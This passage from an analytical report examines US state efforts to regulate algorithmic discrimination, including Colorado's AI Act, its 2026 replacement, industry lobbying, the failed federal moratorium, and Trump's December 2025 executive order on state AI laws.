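Companies found the middle option unclear, and civil rights groups thought it protected too few people. Bauer-Kahan's bills moved from the narrowest option to the broadest. AB 331 used "controlling factor", while AB 1018 covered systems that "make or facilitate" a decision and expressly excluded calculators and spreadsheets.

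Pluribus News' *Lawmakers pen bipartisan op-ed on AI regulation* reported that more than 60 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter in late 2024 promising draft bills for 2025. The signers included Maroney and three legislators who appear in Gross's articles: Bauer-Kahan, Griffith and Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado sponsor. So Gross was quoting members of one network, though a reader of her articles would think they were working separately.

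The letter, published by IAPP, lists three shared beliefs: states need strong privacy laws, people have a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and humans must be able to oversee important systems. It warns of bias and cites Colorado's law as one example of 2024 legislation, but it does not list a duty to prevent discrimination among the shared beliefs. It says that members do not necessarily endorse one another's drafts.

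### What happened to the Colorado-style bills

By mid-January 2025, MultiState had found 11 of these bills in seven states. Most shared the Colorado act's core requirements of reasonable care against bias, impact assessments, and notice to the people affected. Hawaii's bill would also have let individuals sue for up to $10,000 per violation. MultiState saw a "decent chance" that at least one bill would soon become law and take effect, but none passed in that form.

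In Connecticut, Maroney tried again with a new SB 2. Lamont said in January that he did not want to slow innovation or make a young programmer feel safer working in Georgia. The Senate passed a reduced version focused mainly on transparency, but it did not become law.

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Critics compared bills like this one to the European Union's AI Act. According to Gluck and colleagues, civil society groups replied that the Virginia and Colorado texts shared some of the Act's definitions but were much narrower.

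Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas who had signed the open letter, introduced HB 1709, an ambitious version of the Colorado model. Texas instead enacted a narrower bill, HB 149, which prohibits AI systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under HB 149, unequal impact alone does not prove intent, so a lender whose software refused more Black applicants because of their zip codes would not violate it without evidence of intent. The attorney general can demand information from companies, but a company has a defense if it fixes a violation and follows a recognized risk-management framework.

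Gross covers this wave in one sentence of the May 2025 article, saying that California, Virginia and Connecticut came close to enacting similar bills before legislators or governors blocked them. The article doesn't mention Texas, the clearest sign that the idea had some Republican support.

The shared vocabulary lasted longer than the bills. Utah and Montana used parts of Colorado's definitions in much narrower laws in 2025.

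### The turn to narrower laws

Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators turned instead to bills on specific products and industries. By July, 14 states had enacted laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and states had passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. Republican and Democratic states were increasingly working on the same subjects.

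Federal pressure is one possible cause. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened state AI laws but made exceptions for subjects such as child safety, and Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators toward those subjects. The order cannot be the whole explanation, because the retreat had already begun in the first half of 2025 with Virginia's veto and the cuts to Connecticut's bill. Opposition from governors probably mattered at least as much.

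The change is clearest in Connecticut, where the broad model began. Its new law, SB 5, combines separate rules on chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, whistleblowers at AI companies, and employment. S&P Global (2026) reported that employers must tell workers and job applicants when they use automated decision tools and disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs. Workers also get rights over the personal data used in employment decisions. SB 5 covers more subjects than Colorado's replacement law but fewer kinds of decision, since these rights do not apply to mortgage decisions.

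Thompson, whom Gross had interviewed a year earlier, told S&P Global that a company complying with Colorado's new law may already have done much of what Connecticut's employment rules require. That overlap is consistent with the working group's open letter, whose signers had agreed on notice, rights over personal data and human review. Those provisions are mostly what survived in Colorado and Connecticut, while the duty to prevent discrimination never had the same support.

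Other states may still copy Colorado's broader coverage. Rachel Marmor, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told S&P Global that this may depend on whether the replacement law avoids the legal and political trouble the 2024 act faced.

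## What did Gross report about the industry's opposition, and how well do its arguments hold up?

Gross reports four main objections to laws like Colorado's: key terms were vague, duties applied before anyone had suffered discrimination, regulation would help foreign competitors, and differing state rules would be costly. The complaint about vague terms is the strongest, and Colorado's attorney general thought the law needed fixing. The largest forecasts of lost jobs are much weaker. Gross writes little about how companies lobbied, but other reporters covered it closely.

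### Vague terms

Arsen Kourinian's example was the exemption for "narrow procedural tasks", which the Colorado AI Act did not define. *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes a stronger version of the complaint, using the example of software that filters out incomplete job applications. Checking for blank fields is clerical, but an applicant the filter removes loses the chance of a job. An employer could reasonably have been unsure whether the exemption applied, and each violation carried a fine of up to $20,000.

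But the foundation goes too far in claiming that the act gave no guidance on how much an AI system must contribute to a decision, since the act defined "substantial factor".

Some companies wanted a narrower law as well as a clearer one. Among other edits to the act, the Business Software Alliance, which represents large technology companies, proposed limiting "consequential decision" to a deployer's decisions that affected a person's eligibility for something and resulted in its provision, denial or terms (BSA, 2024). The law might then not have covered a score that only moved an applicant down a shortlist.

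But the act's critics also included Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have enforced it. He called it "really problematic" in August 2025, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law Update*. Legislators later conceded part of Kourinian's point by tightening the exemption in the 2026 replacement.

### Risk before harm

Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper.ai asked whether Colorado was shifting its focus from actual discrimination to the risk of it. The strongest form of this objection is that a company must pay for assessments even if its tool never harms anyone, and that there is always one more risk it could look for.

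Gross follows this with Krista Griffith's reply that life-changing decisions should be transparent and traceable, partly so that people can learn where the technology goes wrong. That is a good argument for explaining a refused mortgage, but it does not justify requiring companies to look for risks in advance. A better reason for that requirement is that the company using a tool may be the only one with enough data to notice a pattern across a whole group. Cerkovnik identified a real drawback, but waiting for a proven case would leave much discrimination undiscovered.

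The Reason Foundation also objected that the act counted statistical disparities as discrimination, whereas most Colorado cases require proof of intent. But the act covered only impacts that were already unlawful.

### Competition and jobs

Kourinian told Gross there was a "legitimate concern" about other countries getting ahead. In the moratorium article, Gross quotes similar testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who credited American success in AI partly to light regulation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replied that good regulation would not stop California's tech industry from thriving and would build trust between companies and their users. Neither side gave Gross any evidence for its claims.

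The argument doesn't apply well to Colorado's act. The act applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a foreign company selling hiring software there would have had the same duties as an American one. It also didn't limit how powerful a model a company could build. A developer that moved its offices from Denver to Texas would still have been covered if it kept selling tools for decisions about Coloradans.

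A more plausible worry is that compliance costs would slow growth within Colorado. The most prominent estimate comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise. It used an economic model to project effects in 2030 under several assumptions:

| Assumption | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Lost GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital investment grows 17% less | 328 | $61 million |
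| Venture capital investment grows 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries that use AI | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The two percentages for venture capital come from a 2018 study of the European Union's general privacy law, which covered far more business activity than Colorado's act. For the lowest estimate, the institute projected that Colorado venture capital would grow by $292 million in 2026 and subtracted 17% of that growth, or about $50 million.

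The institute reached its headline figure of 30,359 jobs by applying the fall in money raised per venture deal to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth. That made the job estimate about 40 times larger, with no evidence that the sector would shrink in proportion. The 1% cost increase is also an assumption, which the institute describes as minimal. Its report mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so it can't show whether the act's benefits would have exceeded its costs.

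An opinion column, The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), repeats the figures of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs. It also cites a Colorado Chamber Foundation report for the claim that the act's passage helped cause a "tech-exodus". Fear of a future law can affect investment, so this could be true even though Colorado never enforced the act. But Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, reports that Denver-area companies raised about $1.7 billion in venture capital in the second quarter of 2025, up sharply from the previous quarter, while investment fell nationally. This is weak evidence too, because a few large deals can dominate one quarter.

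### The cost of differing state rules

A company that operates nationally may face different definitions, notices and deadlines in each state. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of Trustible, told Gross that this "patchwork" could help by pushing Congress to act on an industry it sees as important for growth and national security. Trustible sells software that helps companies comply with AI rules, so it stands to gain from such rules. Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant, told Gross that federal guidelines would make things simpler for every state, but it was unclear when Congress would seriously consider them.

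The cost is real, but comprehensive laws have added little to it so far, since only Colorado enacted one and never enforced it. Legislators in the multistate working group were trying to reduce the problem by agreeing on common definitions, but business groups opposed many of the resulting bills. States then adopted different rules. Texas chose a test of intent, Connecticut required employment notices, and Colorado required explanations of individual decisions. Companies avoided the heavier duties of the shared model when it was defeated, but the rules they face are less uniform.

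### Lobbying in Colorado

Gross's May 2025 article reports that Colorado's attempt to amend the act ended "without a resolution", but doesn't explain why. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*, from the same month, gives more detail. Robert Rodriguez's amendments would have narrowed the act significantly, but many in the technology sector wanted more. Brianna Titone, the House sponsor, said that Colorado's venture capital investors were still unhappy after months of negotiation. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance said that the 2024 election had "emboldened" opponents of regulation, and that officials feared economic harm if they moved too fast.

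The dispute resumed in the special session of August 2025, three months after Gross's article. In *Colorado’s AI Act*, Simon describes four rival bills. Two would have repealed all or nearly all of the act, and a third would have limited it to employment and public safety. Rodriguez's bill, SB 4, would have rewritten the act with more emphasis on disclosure. Unions and consumer groups backed SB 4, while the industry backed a competing bill from Michael Carter, another Democrat.

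More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios count that Simon quotes. Amazon, health care companies and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, each hired several. Bzdek wrote that the technology industry hired all 150, but the count includes lobbyists for other industries. Bzdek's figure of $69.6 million for Colorado lobbying in 2023–24 covers every subject, so it doesn't show what companies spent on the AI act.

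Opposition extended well beyond technology companies. About 200 business leaders wrote to Governor Polis about the act. Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025) reported that the mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators to delay it, citing lost jobs and millions of dollars in implementation costs.

### The compromise that failed

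Consumer advocates, some technology companies and others reached a tentative deal on 24 August. It collapsed the next day, mainly over liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

SB 4 would have made developers and deployers *jointly and severally liable* for violations, which generally means that either can be made to pay the full amount. If a Denver hotel chain's hiring tool violated the law, the tool's developer might have had to pay the full amount and then try to recover the hotel chain's share.

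The bill at first protected companies from this liability in some circumstances. According to Simon, Rodriguez removed those protections during the Senate debate, then tried to save the deal by withdrawing the liability provision, but it was too late. Rodriguez had already given up a requirement to tell rejected people the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. Legislators settled for a delay.

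Each side explained the failure differently. Rodriguez said that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but "big tech" rejected the liability. Titone accused technology companies of demanding too much influence over the drafting, and removed her name from the bill in protest. In StateScoop's *Colorado legislature approves delaying state AI act by five months* (2025), Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance said only that the deal "fell short" and called for clearer, more practical rules. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce blamed a rushed process.

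Rodriguez's explanation is the most convincing, because the Sun also identified liability as the main obstacle. It also explains why businesses were divided, since joint liability would have exposed software companies to their customers' mistakes. But Rodriguez probably made agreement harder by removing the protections late. Furman's complaint about haste was fair too. Before the session, Rodriguez had also said it was the wrong place to settle the issue.

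Simon argued that the industry had not really won, because the act survived intact and the politics had turned against the act's opponents. But less than nine months later, in May 2026, the replacement law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination and required courts to divide fault between developers and deployers. Those terms are much closer to what software companies wanted. Rodriguez said the new bill struck "an appropriate balance", according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). But he also told a Senate committee that the original act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending, Westword reported.

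### The Workday model bill

In early 2024 The Record, a news site, published a model bill that the human resources company Workday had reportedly written and promoted to state legislators. Gross covered the discrimination lawsuit against Workday that October, but not the company's part in drafting legislation.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 for the model bill's text. Their study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, was a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They split each bill into sentences and compared those of at least ten words, scoring each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" if at least ten sentences from the model bill scored 80% or more against that bill's text.

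Nine bills met that threshold for Workday's text: three in 2023, five in 2024 and one in early 2025. Illinois had three, California two, and New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island one each. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the drop in 2025, though the data for that year cover less than four months.

It is fairer to compare the nine bills with the 319 that the researchers classed as consumer protection and system regulation than with all 1,804, most of which concerned other subjects, such as deepfakes or study groups. Advocacy groups use the same technique. Twelve bills, including a federal one that the ACLU endorsed, closely matched a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

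The comparison does not link Workday's text to Colorado's act. No Colorado bill met the threshold. Neither did Connecticut's SB 2, the model for the act, although The Record had listed SB 2 among the bills with similarities. The method can miss borrowed ideas that have been reworded, and it cannot show who gave a legislator the text.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025, a House committee advanced a proposal to stop states from enforcing any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI or helped companies deploy it. Gross reported that the proposal was part of a budget bill that also included $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI.

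Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that AI needed regulation but that Congress should provide it. That argument is weak because, as Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out, the proposal contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. Titone told Gross that ten years was "astronomical" given the speed of AI development, and that a free-for-all would expose people to harms nobody had yet imagined. The 40 attorneys general argued in their letter that the ban would take away existing rights and keep attorneys general from protecting consumers. They wanted federal rules on high-risk AI in addition to state laws.

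The following week, however, Pluribus News reported that Governor Polis, who had signed Colorado's act, had signaled support for a moratorium that would have made it unenforceable.

Hall doubted that the moratorium would pass, because legislators would struggle to justify it in a budget bill. It did fail, though the full House approved it first. Gundani (2025), in *AI Regulation and Federalism*, describes what happened next. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium because they wanted consistent rules, while 17 Republican governors opposed it. A five-year compromise did not win enough support in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, initially backed the moratorium but turned against it, saying that Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

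Blackburn's reason was similar to Hall's other argument, that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. The lack of a replacement seems to have mattered more than the awkward fit with a budget bill.

### The December 2025 executive order

Republicans tried again in November 2025, but Congress declined to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists its main instructions:

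- The attorney general must form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws and set out when states with such laws lose certain federal broadband funds.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard.
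- White House advisers must draft a law to preempt state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

The order singles out Colorado's act, claiming it would force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The quotation leaves out the word "unlawful", which comes just before that phrase in the act. A lender could comply without falsifying anyone's credit risk, for example by dropping a variable that disadvantages a group but doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

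An executive order cannot override state law by itself, and Ropes & Gray explains that companies must keep complying with a state's law until a court blocks it. The government's legal arguments also face obstacles. The Supreme Court has held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has effects in other states, and the FTC usually enforces federal consumer law alongside the states. The government would also find it hard to show that state rules conflict with a federal framework because, according to the order itself, none exists.

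The order has so far had more effect through political pressure. Levy (2026) reports in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that a Utah bill on advanced AI stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it. Florida's House speaker cited Trump's position when the chamber refused to advance an AI bill. Levy wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of challenging a state AI law in court, but the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April.

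### Preemption in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules, and no court had ruled on the administration's theories. In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflicted, but Colorado had already replaced that act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

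The main bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that an earlier draft from June would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The current bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws and state rules for deployers, so it is far narrower than the moratorium Obernolte defended in 2025.

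This is roughly the pressure for federal action that Gamino-Cheong predicted, though it has taken more than two years and has not produced a law. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick path to a law. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan wants to rewrite the bill so that it sets only a minimum standard and more protective state laws remain in force.

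Even the current version would leave most of Colorado's new law in place. A bank would still have to explain how its software contributed to refusing a mortgage, because the bank is a deployer. Colorado's documentation requirement for developers is less certain to survive, since a court might treat the documentation as a form of risk transparency.
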